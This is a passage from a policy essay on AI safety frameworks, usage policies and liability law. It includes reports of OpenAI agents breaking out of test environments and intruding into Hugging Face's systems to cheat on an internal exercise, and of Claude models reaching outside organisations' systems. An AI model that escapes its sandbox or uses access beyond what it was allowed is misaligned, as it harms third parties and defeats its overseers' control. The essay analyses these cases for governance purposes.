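OpenAI's technical report of 26 August was more critical of the company. CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* reports that the behaviour had emerged in OpenAI's research environment more than two months before the attack, and that OpenAI blamed poor alignment as much as poor security. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI had missed, or failed to act on, several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and breaking out of their test environments.

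Anthropic had the same problem as OpenAI. Mondaq's *AI Gone Rogue* (2026) reports that OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review its own cyber tests, and that Anthropic found several Claude models had got into the systems of three organisations, two of which had not noticed. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left some of the test environments connected.

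### What a usage prohibition could have reached

OpenAI's usage policy binds its customers, and no customer was involved. Article 5 of the AI Act doesn't mention hacking. That leaves the ordinary law against hacking, which in the United States is mainly the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act.

Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, points out that the Act covers people who "intentionally" access a computer without authorisation. OpenAI's staff did not intend the intrusion, and a model is not a legal person. If an employee had broken into Hugging Face to cheat on an internal exercise, OpenAI would have been liable however carefully it had hired and trained that employee. But that liability depends on a wrong by an employee, and a model is not an employee and has no legal duties.

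A victim would therefore have to show that OpenAI or its staff had been negligent, which Weil thought could be difficult. The best argument would be that OpenAI was wrong to relax the models' safeguards, but testing a less restricted model is useful, and the decision may have been reasonable given what OpenAI knew. He wrote in July, before OpenAI's technical report. The missed warnings make negligence easier to argue, because a company that has already seen its models break out has less excuse for not expecting it again.

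According to Mondaq, a company that deliberately switches off safeguards while leaving a connection to the outside might be liable under the Act's recklessness provision, and injured parties might be able to sue. However, that provision applies to someone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation and then recklessly causes damage. Recklessness about the damage doesn't obviously make up for the missing intent to break in. The Act also rules out civil claims under it for negligent software design, which OpenAI could cite in its defence.

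Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, doubts that a criminal case would succeed. He says in The Straits Times' *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?* that the company would have to be at least reckless, which he defines as being "substantially certain the crime would occur" and willing to go ahead anyway. He expects civil cases to be harder for later defendants, who can't claim that nobody could have foreseen such an attack.

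Hugging Face's chief executive said on 31 July that the company would not take legal action for the time being. On 29 September a public interest law group sued OpenAI, arguing that it "is responsible for the conduct of its agents" (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* reports that the group filed in a California state court and accuses OpenAI of failing to control hundreds of agents that it knew were running without proper safeguards. These are allegations, and the legal question was still open that autumn. Johnson (2026), in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*, describes lawmakers and lawyers debating whether to rely on the hacking statute, Federal Trade Commission regulation or new federal law.

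Small changes to the facts would have made the case much easier. If an engineer had told the models to take the answers from Hugging Face, the hacking statute would plainly have applied to the engineer. If a customer's agent had carried out the same attack, OpenAI could have suspended the account to protect others without establishing what the customer intended. The models' abilities and the damage could be identical in all three versions, but in the real one there was no obvious person who had committed the prohibited hacking.

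### Why the framework didn't prevent it

A framework avoids this difficulty because it binds the developer, applies before release and doesn't depend on anyone's intent. OpenAI's framework still did not prevent the attack. GPT-5.6 Sol had reached only the High capability threshold, so OpenAI needed safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal deployment but not throughout development. It is unclear whether a test, even one with hundreds of agents, counts as deployment.

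The framework also depends on tests like this one. To find out how dangerous its models were, OpenAI had to remove some of their protections, which itself created a risk. A developer that skipped such tests would avoid that risk in the short term but would release its models without knowing how dangerous they were.

Toh (2026) argues in *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI* that safeguards must cover risky uses of advanced models out of public view, as well as public releases. OpenAI has moved in this direction. In November, it wrote that the incident had shown why it should not rely on isolated test environments alone. The company now considers it responsible to train frontier models without live internet access, and it has teams of its strongest models try to escape so it can find weaknesses in their containment.

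Weil also proposes changing the law to make AI companies liable in the way that keepers of wild animals are. Someone who keeps a tiger has to pay for a mauling even if the cage was well built, because a tiger remains dangerous however careful its keeper is. Capability would trigger such a rule, since the liability follows from what the tiger can do, but a court would enforce it. Under this rule, Hugging Face wouldn't have needed to prove intent or negligence.

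Under the proposal, a developer would have to pay for accidents that no reasonable precaution could have prevented, which might discourage it from running useful tests. Liability also works poorly for the largest dangers, because a company can't pay for more damage than the company is worth.

### Persuasion: from a threshold to a ban on uses

Developers can also move a danger from one kind of rule to the other. OpenAI's first framework rated persuasion on four levels. The highest, Critical, meant that a model could produce content that would persuade almost anyone to act against their own interests.

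OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework in version 2. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists what would address it instead: the Model Spec, which describes how OpenAI's models should behave; restrictions on using OpenAI's products for political campaigning or lobbying; and investigations of misuse, such as covert influence operations.

thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, quotes the company's reasons. OpenAI believed that many of the problems "require solutions at a systemic or societal level", and that persuasion didn't meet the framework's criteria for severe harm. OpenAI did not specify there which criterion persuasion failed. thezvi thought the only plausible candidate was the one that requires harm to be instantaneous or irremediable.

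The move changed what OpenAI has to do before a release. Suppose its next model is twice as good as the last at changing voters' minds. Under the first framework, a high enough persuasion score would have prevented the release. Under version 2, OpenAI could release the model without measuring this ability and then look for customers using the model in campaigns.

One AI safety researcher, speaking anonymously to Goldman and Kahn, thought it reasonable to leave malicious persuasion to the terms of service. Malicious persuasion is hard to test for before release and less clear-cut than help with a chemical weapon. Persuasive ability also has good uses. Researchers at Cornell and MIT found that conversations with chatbots could lead people to question conspiracy theories. A model needs much the same skill to talk someone out of a false belief as to talk them into one, so a rule about purposes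 can separate the two better than a rule about skill.

Oren Etzioni, the former head of the Allen Institute for AI, thought OpenAI was wrong to downgrade the danger of persuasion while language models were becoming more persuasive. Courtney Radsch, who works on AI ethics at several research organisations, objected that OpenAI had ignored context, since persuasion can be far more dangerous to children or to people in authoritarian states.

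thezvi attacked the criterion itself. Society can correct many harms once they have started, but people may not want to correct this one, because the model has persuaded them not to. A sufficiently persuasive model could even convince its users that it wasn't persuasive. In that case the harm could be permanent even though each conversation looked harmless and reversible.

His objection is strong for extreme abilities but weaker for ordinary propaganda, which journalists and rival campaigns can expose. OpenAI could have kept the Critical threshold and left ordinary propaganda to its usage policy. The threshold would also have covered a model that manipulates people for its own ends. A ban on campaigning doesn't address such a model, because there may be no customer who broke a rule. The usage policy didn't help at Hugging Face for the same reason.

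The Model Spec applies to the model's own conduct, but it describes how OpenAI wants its models to behave rather than how they actually behave. In October 2026 OpenAI reorganised it around five values, including human agency. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that OpenAI acknowledged its current models did not yet fully reflect the new version. OpenAI also partly covers persuasion again, because its separate governance framework for its legal duties includes harmful manipulation.

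### A threshold that depends on use

Conversely, Anthropic's policy includes a framework rule that depends on use. Its misalignment threshold, listed under the heading "Capability or usage threshold", depends partly on how much people rely on a model, so an existing Claude model could cross it just because people gave it more work.

This shows that "capability against usage" is too simple a label, although the row doesn't forbid the use. Anthropic may give Claude as much work as it likes, but must report on the risk once the threshold is reached. A usage prohibition on the same subject would bar any AI system from writing training code without human approval, and Anthropic would break it the first time a model did so.

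The row for automated research goes further because it includes a real usage prohibition, the internal usage policy that Anthropic recommends. This policy would forbid certain actions by a developer's own staff, as an ordinary usage policy does for customers, but the developer would adopt it because of a capability threshold.

### When enforcing a usage policy is a safeguard

The two kinds of rule also overlap when a developer closes a customer's account. Anthropic expects a strong argument for safety to require restricting the model's behaviour, quickly detecting and punishing usage policy violations, or both. The developer must also make a strong case that jailbreaks can't reliably defeat these measures. GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI* lists monitoring and access control among five current safeguard practices.

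If Anthropic suspends a user who keeps asking how to make a nerve agent, it is enforcing a contract against that user and doing part of what its own framework requires. But the user's duties and the company's are separate. A user who hides the request well enough to escape detection has broken the usage policy, while Anthropic may have kept to its framework. If Anthropic switched off its monitoring, it would be dropping a safeguard its framework requires, even if every customer was following the usage policy.

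Most of the protection comes from the staff and software that detect the request, and a developer should get credit for those in its risk assessment, not for the wording of the ban.

### Vetted access

Developers combine the two kinds of rule most closely when they give approved users help that they refuse to everyone else. On 5 November 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a model for finding and exploiting security flaws. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that it went to selected customers of Daybreak Red, OpenAI's access tier for advanced security work. All approved customers in that tier were to get it within weeks. TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model* reports that OpenAI introduced the Red tier in August, along with a Blue one.

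The reason for the restriction is clear from OpenAI's own figures. With the model's help, researchers found 81 previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser that its maker classified as high severity. They also developed working attacks on 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet, and 588 of these flaws were previously unknown. A list of these flaws can help defenders repair the software, but it can also help criminals attack a very large number of computers.

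OpenAI's capability rule is why the model needs protection, and a usage rule determines who may use the model and for what. An approved tester may use it to attack a client's network with the client's permission, but not a network whose owner hasn't agreed. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* says the company also trained the model to stay within the scope researchers set, so the limit doesn't rely only on the customer's promise.

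Anthropic's exemptions from its biological filters work similarly. Its 2024 policy revision allowed for them by setting different requirements for different users. A system open to the general public had to withstand intensive red-teaming, but for sufficiently trusted users Anthropic could rely on a combination of access controls and monitoring. A vaccine researcher whose employer Anthropic has checked can therefore get an answer that Anthropic withholds from an anonymous account asking the same question.

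A weakness of vetting is that it assesses people only when they apply. Approved users may later decide to misuse their access, share a password or lose control of an account. If a programme has 2,000 users and each account has an independent 0.1% chance a year of falling into the wrong hands, the chance that at least one does so within the year is about 86% (1 − 0.999²⁰⁰⁰). A developer therefore still has to monitor approved users and be able to cut off their access quickly.

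### Which differences survive

The common distinction between voluntary frameworks and binding usage prohibitions is weak. A company writes its own usage policy, can change it and can decline to enforce it, so the policy leaves the company about as free as a framework does. Governments have also begun to attach legal duties to the contents of frameworks, which OpenAI addresses in its Frontier Governance Framework. A promise to protect a dangerous model's weights is still a capability rule if a legislature adds a fine for breaking it.

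Looking at whom a rule binds is a better way to tell the two kinds apart. A framework puts duties on the developer, while most usage prohibitions put them on whoever uses the model. The exceptions are mostly statutes. Article 5 of the EU AI Act binds sellers as well as users, and a developer that used emotion recognition on its own staff in Europe would have to obey it like any other employer.

The trigger is an even more reliable test, provided that it includes reliance on a model as well as the model's abilities. A developer whose model reaches a threshold has to do something, such as add a filter or publish a report, even if all its customers are honest. Under a usage prohibition, honest customers only have to refrain from certain acts. Looking at the trigger helps to separate the duties in a mixed arrangement such as Daybreak Red. OpenAI must protect GPT-6 Cyber because of what it can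 do, while the tester's duty to stay off other people's networks doesn't depend on the model's abilities.

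## Frameworks under law: what becomes enforceable

Several legislatures have attached penalties to frameworks. California's law has applied since January 2026, New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027, Illinois requires audits from 2028, and the European Union imposes duties on developers of general-purpose models. These laws bind developers and do not change how customers may use a model.

How tightly a law binds the developer depends on what it demands. Suppose a company has a model that could help someone build a biological weapon, and promises not to release it until its filter stops 99% of test attacks. A law could impose any of five duties on this company:

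| Legal duty | How the company would break it |
|---|---|
| Publish a framework | It keeps the 99% rule in an internal memo |
| Follow the framework | It releases the model with a filter that stops 95% |
| Report truthfully | It announces 99% after measuring 95% |
| Undergo an audit | It refuses to show an independent auditor the test results |
| Meet a standard set by the state | It reaches 99% when the law demands 99.9% |

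Only a state standard prevents the company from setting the 99% figure itself. Under the other duties, the company could lower its promise to 90%, publish the change, describe it truthfully and pass its audit.

### California's SB 53

SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, made California the first US state with a statute specifically on frontier AI safety, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. It covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The heaviest duties, including publishing a framework, apply only to large developers, defined as those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Smaller developers that train such models must still report serious incidents and avoid false statements about catastrophic risk.

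A large developer must write a framework, publish it and comply with it. The framework must describe, among other things, the company's capability thresholds, its safeguards, its protection of unreleased weights, and how it decides whether to release a model or use it extensively inside the company. It must also cover the risks of internal use, including the risk that a model gets around its overseers. But the statute doesn't specify where to set thresholds or how well safeguards must work, so a company could set a threshold too high to be useful and still have a lawful framework.

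California's law defines catastrophe much more broadly than the companies do. It covers an incident in which a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, by helping with a weapon, committing certain crimes without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control. If an AI agent's cyberattack did $2 billion of damage, that would be twice California's threshold but only about 1% of the economic harm that OpenAI counts as severe.

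Companies can still revise their frameworks at will, but SB 53 requires a developer that makes a material change to publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. On a literal reading, the company in the example could lower its promise to 90% on Monday, release the model on Tuesday, and explain the change some weeks later.

According to Anthropic, which endorsed the bill, developers must also publish a report on their risk assessments before they deploy a powerful new model, protect whistleblowers, and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days. They must give the state confidential summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally.

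The legislature weakened the bill before passing it. In July 2025 it included annual outside audits of whether developers complied with their own safety protocols, according to an analysis by the California Assembly. The audits would have started in 2030, to give the young industry of AI auditors time to grow. The final law contains no such requirement. A September analysis by the California Assembly lists further cuts:

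- The maximum penalty fell from $10 million to $1 million.
- Companies no longer had to publish risk assessments of models they use internally. The state receives summaries instead and keeps them confidential.
- The ban on false or misleading statements no longer covered those a company made in good faith and with reasonable grounds.
- Contractors lost the whistleblower protections that employees kept.
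- Some kinds of incident became reportable only if they caused actual harm.

The last change matters because a serious intrusion into another company's systems, such as the Hugging Face break-in, can fall outside SB 53's clearest categories of critical safety incident. The law counts a loss of control over a model as a critical safety incident if it causes death or bodily injury, and the break-in injured nobody. Another category covers models that deceive their developer to get around its controls in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk, but it excludes tests designed to provoke that behaviour. OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment, but establishing whether they deceived the company and whether the exclusion applied would take a detailed legal argument.

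Only the state's Attorney General can sue to enforce these duties, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* puts Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8 billion, or about $1 million every eight minutes. A developer would probably worry more about the publicity of a lawsuit than about the penalty.

### New York and Illinois

The final version of New York's RAISE Act closely follows California's law, with the same thresholds for computing power and revenue. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California, and creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee them. The Attorney General can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

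The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 was stronger. It prohibited large developers from deploying a frontier model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A company could have fully followed its own framework and still lost in court because the framework was too lax. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that brought the law closer to California's and removed the prohibition, among other provisions.

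Starting in 2028, Illinois's SB 315 requires the audits that California dropped. Without an audit, the developer holds nearly all the evidence. If a company claims that its filter stops 99% of attacks, a prosecutor who has only its published report can't tell whether the true figure is 95%, though an auditor with access to the test results can. But an audit against the company's own framework would not establish whether 99% was good enough.

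### The European Union's duties

The EU AI Act regulates general-purpose models separately from the forbidden practices in Article 5. The strictest duties apply to models with systemic risk, which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. This threshold is a tenth of California's, and the Act sets no minimum revenue, so it can cover smaller companies and less powerful models.

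The provider of such a model must test it, including with simulated attacks, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents, and keep the model adequately secure. The state sets this standard, though in general terms, so the European Commission could find that a developer had reduced a risk too little even if the developer had kept every promise in its framework.

A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives companies a way to show that they comply with the Act. Under its safety and security chapter, a company writes a framework, gives it to the Commission's AI Office, and defines in advance which risks it will accept. It proceeds with a model only if it judges the risks acceptable by those criteria. A company that doesn't sign must show by other means that it complies. The Code requires less public disclosure than California's law does, since signatories need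 to publish only summaries, and only where this helps to assess or reduce the risk.

The Commission has been able to fine these providers since August 2026. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with revenue of $16.8 billion every quarter, the maximum would be about $2 billion. The Commission can also order a provider to reduce a risk, or to restrict or withdraw a model.

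| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duties | Developers above 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue | The same | Providers of models with systemic risk, presumed above 10²⁵ operations |
| Publish a framework | Yes | Yes | Signatories send it to the AI Office and publish a summary only where needed |
| Follow it | Yes | Yes | Signatories agree to |
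| Report truthfully | Ban on materially false or misleading statements | Similar ban | Fines for misleading information given to the Commission |
| Undergo an audit | No | No | No general audit, but the Code often calls for outside evaluators |
| Meet a state standard | No | No | Yes, in general terms |
| Enforcer | Attorney General | Attorney General | European Commission |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of turnover or €15 million |

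Companies strongly influenced these rules. Williams and Freund describe the voluntary frameworks as a foundation for all three laws. They also think the information in Anthropic's Risk Reports broadly matches what developers must report privately to California and under the European Code. Much of what the laws require is therefore work that careful companies already did, and the laws matter most for companies that would otherwise skip it.

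### The accusation against OpenAI

The first public accusation under SB 53 came less than six weeks after the law took effect. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, on 5 February 2026. The *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* (2026) reports that OpenAI treated the model as High for biology, as it had other recent models. It was also the first model OpenAI treated as High for cybersecurity.

At that level, OpenAI's framework calls for safeguards against both misalignment and malicious users. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, argued that OpenAI had released the model without the misalignment safeguards and had therefore violated a framework that California law required it to follow.

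Nolan reports that OpenAI said the group had misread the framework, which required the extra safeguards only when high cyber ability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy. The company believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this autonomy, based on proxy tests and the judgement of its experts, including the Safety Advisory Group. It conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous and said it had tried to clarify the meaning in the model's safety report.

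Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, replied that the wording "doesn't look ambiguous" to him. The Midas Project added that OpenAI should have cleared up any ambiguity before the release. It also doubted the finding on autonomy, because an earlier and weaker OpenAI model had already led global benchmarks for completing tasks independently. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive test for long-range autonomy.

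This last point is the weakest part of OpenAI's defence. If the safeguards depend on an ability that nobody can measure well, the company can avoid them whenever its proxy tests come out low. OpenAI treats a possible threshold crossing as a crossing, but that practice did not clearly apply here, because long-range autonomy is only a research category and has no threshold.

SB 53's good-faith exemption might not help OpenAI if a court rejected its reading of its own framework. The exemption covers misleading statements, but the duty to comply with a framework has no matching exception, so an honest misreading could still be a violation. A court would first have to decide how to interpret an ambiguous framework, and the statute gives no rule for this. In many contract disputes, judges interpret unclear terms against the party that wrote them. Doing the same here would give companies a reason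 to write clearly, whereas deferring to the developer would make vague promises the safest option.

Nolan reported on 10 February that California's Attorney General would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. The Midas Project can't bring a case itself, because only the Attorney General can enforce the statute. Tyler Johnston, the group's founder, called the possible violation "especially embarrassing" because SB 53 requires so little. A company chooses its own plan, can change it, and only has to follow it and be honest about it.

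### Why Anthropic has two frameworks

The risk of such an accusation gives a company a reason to keep ambitious promises out of the document the law enforces. Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework on 19 December 2025, becoming the first major AI company to detail how it would comply with SB 53, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025).

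Anthropic said at the time that the new document would be its compliance framework for SB 53 and other regulations. The Responsible Scaling Policy would remain a voluntary statement of what the company considers best practice, even where that exceeds or differs from the law. In version 3.4 of the policy, Anthropic adds that it wants to keep it focused on the company's most important measures against catastrophe, rather than expand it to address every legal obligation.

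The definitions of "catastrophic risk" also conflict. Anthropic uses the term in its policy to mean something like an existential threat, while California's definition starts at 51 deaths. A single document would have to use both meanings or adopt California's lower threshold throughout.

| | Frontier Compliance Framework | Responsible Scaling Policy 3.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Comply with SB 53 and other regulation | Set out Anthropic's voluntary policy |
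| Dangers | Cyberattack; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; sabotage and loss of control | Chemical and biological weapons; misaligned systems; automated research |
| Meaning of catastrophe | The legal definition where a law sets one | The most severe potential harms |
| If Anthropic breaks it | Penalty of up to $1 million per violation in California | Mostly criticism |

Anthropic's compliance framework is broader than its Responsible Scaling Policy in one important respect. It describes how the company deals with cyber offence, for which the policy has no threshold.

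Calvin, quoted by thezvi, complains that the compliance framework "contains no binding provisions whatsoever on internal deployments". If he is right, the gap is serious, because Anthropic's greatest near-term concern about misaligned models is their use inside the company.

SB 53 requires a large developer to describe in its framework how it manages the risks of internal use. Read literally, this makes it unlawful to omit the subject entirely, but the description can be very weak. A company could write that it "considers monitoring where appropriate" without committing to monitor anything. Calvin's criticism is about the absence of binding rules, so it could still apply to a framework that covers every topic the statute lists.

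Two pieces of evidence support his claim that there are few binding rules. When Anthropic introduced the framework, it mentioned sabotage, loss of control and protection of the weights, but no limit on when staff may start using a new model. According to thezvi's summary of his reply to Calvin, Amodei defended the compliance framework as necessary for flexibility, which is a reason for having few binding rules and doesn't contradict the claim.

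The Responsible Scaling Policy hardly restricts internal deployment either, so the comparison with it is less damaging than it sounds. Apart from the commitments about competitors, its rules on internal models require Anthropic to monitor and report but let it keep using the model. If Anthropic moved these rules into its compliance framework, California could penalise the company for missing a report but still couldn't stop it from using the model.

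The voluntary policy is still partly subject to the law even when the documents are kept separate. SB 53 bans developers from making false statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it, wherever they make them. If Anthropic knowingly misdescribed its safeguards in a Risk Report, it could probably face a penalty even though the report comes from the voluntary policy.

In another post about Amodei's proposals, thezvi argues that Anthropic has shown it will write one document for the law and another "for real". He expects that other companies could just as easily game a duty to publish risk assessments. A company might have an honest reason to keep two documents, since it could be sued for missing its most ambitious goals if they were in the enforceable one. But a duty to follow a framework achieves little by itself, because the company decides which promises to make enforceable.

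In its December 2025 post, Anthropic praised SB 53 for ensuring that companies couldn't abandon such commitments "quietly later". Two months later, it openly removed the Responsible Scaling Policy's promise to pause. SB 53 would have allowed the change even if the promise had been in the compliance framework, as long as Anthropic published a justification.

### False statements to customers and investors

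Older laws can also apply to a company that misdescribes its framework. The US Federal Trade Commission can act against deceptive business practices, which include claims likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that affects their choices. It doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive. If a developer won hospital customers by advertising that its filter stopped 99% of attacks when its own tests found 95%, the commission would have a fairly simple case.

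A broken promise to pause would be harder to pursue. The company may have made the promise sincerely, and most people who pay for a chatbot don't choose it for the developer's rules on future training.

Investors have stronger protection when a company first sells shares to the public. Under the Securities Act of 1933, buyers can sue over a material misstatement or misleading omission in the registration document, usually without proving intent. Anthropic's prospectus covers its safety decisions and its threshold for automated research. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports a warning that the company regularly makes judgement calls about whether a model is safe enough to release. Anthropic can't guarantee that its safeguards will be adequate or that it will recognise every ability it ought to restrict. It also warned that its models could develop faster than it can put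 adequate safety measures in place, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*.

These warnings inform investors and also protect Anthropic, because a shareholder who lost money after a dangerous release could hardly claim that the company had promised perfect safeguards. But they don't excuse false statements about past events, and describing something that has already happened as only a possibility can mislead investors. Securities law therefore gave Anthropic a strong reason, regardless of what its framework required, to add in November that the acceleration it had warned of had already occurred.

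The public wording of Anthropic's August Risk Report would be a harder case. Its claim that the acceleration was less than twofold was true, but it could still mislead by omitting how close the confidential estimate was to 2. Anyone who sued over it would have to show that the omission mattered to investors or, under SB 53, that the wording was materially misleading and that Anthropic had no reasonable, good-faith basis for it.

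Securities law is a poor substitute for safety law because it protects shareholders' money. If a company broke its framework, released a dangerous model and became more valuable as a result, its shareholders would have no loss to recover.

### Federal bills and the fight over state law

Congress could replace much of this state law, because federal law overrides conflicting state law and can also expressly bar states from regulating a subject (pre-emption). No comprehensive federal AI law existed in early December 2026, and the main bills differ in how much state law they would preserve.

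Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported in June on a House draft by Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. The following month they introduced the FRONTIER Act, which covers developers that train models above 10²⁶ operations. Section 9(b) would bar states from placing "new substantive obligations" on developers concerning risk disclosure, outside audits or incident reports. Those subjects are the core of the state laws on frameworks, but SB 53 would arguably survive because it is already in force and its obligations are therefore not "new".

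On 19 November Trahan released an outline that would turn the clause into a floor, so states could keep any law more protective than the federal one, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The full text had not appeared by the end of November.

A draft from Senate negotiators would go further in regulating developers while still overriding state AI laws. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports that it would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models. The law would set this standard of care, and courts would decide what it required in each case. A company that followed its own framework could still be liable if a reasonably careful developer would have done more.

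Anthropic circulated its own draft bill in September. According to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*, it would require developers to establish a safety framework, publish transparency reports and report incidents, with periodic assessments by independent evaluators. Developers could pay their evaluators if the pay didn't depend on the results. The bill would override state rules on public risk disclosures, audits and incident reports.

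Under this draft, the government could block a model only with an order from a federal judge, and only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent danger of killing or severely injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. The danger would have to come from a cyberattack, a biological weapon or a model's escape from control. The word "imminent" limits this power considerably. Frameworks are meant to address a danger early, such as when a model becomes able to guide a novice through building a biological weapon. If no one was yet known to be planning such an attack, a judge might find the danger serious but not imminent.

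In thezvi's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, Charlie Bullock calls the draft reasonable but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, mainly because it gives the government almost no rule-making power and a narrower power to shut models down. The FRONTIER Act would give the government strong powers to write detailed rules and to shut down a model in an emergency. Bullock thinks Anthropic's draft is better on auditors' access to information. He also sees a case for limiting the executive's powers, because a president who disliked a particular AI company could abuse them. Anthropic's experience with the Pentagon makes that concern hard to dismiss, but a court could check for abuse without requiring the danger to be imminent.

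Anthropic had earlier argued that Congress should override state law only with a rigorous federal regime. It wanted that regime to meet or exceed the strongest measures in its Advanced AI Framework. After Anthropic's draft bill leaked, Anthony Cimino, the company's head of federal affairs, described the bill as discussion text and promised changes. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, thezvi quotes him as saying that states should keep an important role in areas such as standards for evaluators.

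By November, Amodei's position was clearer. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes a federal law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in the companies, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and measures to pace the frontier. He wants federal law to be mainly a floor, with states free to go further in most areas. He also thinks complying with it should not protect a company from negligence lawsuits. A speed limit would go well beyond SB 53, because the government would restrict development itself instead of requiring a company to write down its own limits.

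The Trump administration has tried to restrain state AI regulation without a statute. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes a December 2025 executive order that set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also cut off some federal broadband money to states with "onerous" AI laws. In July 2026, the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a proposed policy statement under which federal regulation would override some conflicting state laws. The privacy group EPIC argues that neither the president nor the commission can cancel a state law. The executive order doesn't suspend California's SB 53, so developers still have to comply unless a court or Congress decides otherwise.

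Political pressure can take effect before a state passes a law. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that a Utah bill requiring large developers to publish safety plans passed a House committee without dissent. It died in the state Senate after the White House wrote to the majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill.

The November elections improved the prospects for a federal law on frontier models. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) expects the new Democratic majorities to press for one, and finds support in both parties for requiring developers to have risk-based frameworks. But different parties will control Congress and the White House, so the firm considers the law's scope and timing uncertain.

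The states' remaining objection is about speed. Keith (2026) reports in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* that Doug Fiefia, the Republican who wrote the Utah bill, criticised a three-year ban on state rules at a debate on 1 December, saying "Three years is a lifetime in AI". A federal floor would largely meet his objection, but courts might then have to decide which laws are more protective. If a state law required yearly audits but allowed 15 days to report an incident, and the federal law required no audits but allowed only three days, each would be stricter on one point. A judge could compare the laws clause by clause and keep the stricter rule each time, or compare them as a whole and let one replace the other.

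## Arguments for and against a separate class of safety document

A single law could both limit what developers build and ban certain uses of AI, and a company could merge its framework with its usage policy. Anyone who wants to keep frameworks as a separate class of document has to explain what would be lost by combining the two kinds of rule, and why a framework should be given as much weight as a ban when the company that wrote it can change it.

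### A framework governs a different decision

The simplest argument for separation is a reconstruction from how the documents work, rather than the published case of any one author:

1. A framework governs a developer's decisions about a model, many of which come before anyone could misuse it.
2. A usage prohibition governs what someone does with an AI system, or supplies it for.
3. The two kinds of rule therefore need different evidence and often different enforcers.
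4. Rules that need different evidence and enforcers belong in separate documents.

The fourth premise is the weakest. The EU AI Act bans software that infers employees' emotions and also requires developers to test the most powerful models. Although both rules are in one law, different authorities can enforce them, with different maximum fines. A road traffic law can likewise set standards for brakes and forbid drunk driving.

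Supporters of a separate class of document can reply that the Act still keeps the two sets of duties apart, and that merging the rules would do harm. If a single rule banned making or using a model for the purpose of breaking into computers, a developer that built a very skilled hacking model for cyber defenders could leave the weights unprotected without breaking the rule, because it would have no such purpose. The same rule might also prohibit the work of a security tester who has a client's permission.

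This reply justifies separate rules, but they could share a document. It also gives no reason to make either kind of rule voluntary.

### Thresholds need frequent revision

Before he led the rewrite of Anthropic's policy, Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, published much of a second argument. He dealt with immature measurement and the need for revision. The premise about stable prohibitions is a reconstruction:

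1. Nobody can yet measure dangerous abilities reliably.
2. Rules that depend on such measurements will contain mistakes that someone has to correct often.
3. Only the developer can correct them fast enough.
4. Prohibitions should change rarely, because people need to know in advance which acts are forbidden.
5. Thresholds therefore belong in a document that the developer can revise, apart from the prohibitions.

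Karnofsky compared early frameworks to a minimum viable product, a rough first version released to find and fix faults. He thought research alone could take decades to produce a mature understanding of the risks. He also said that premature regulation, or premature pressure to follow voluntary standards, could be badly designed.

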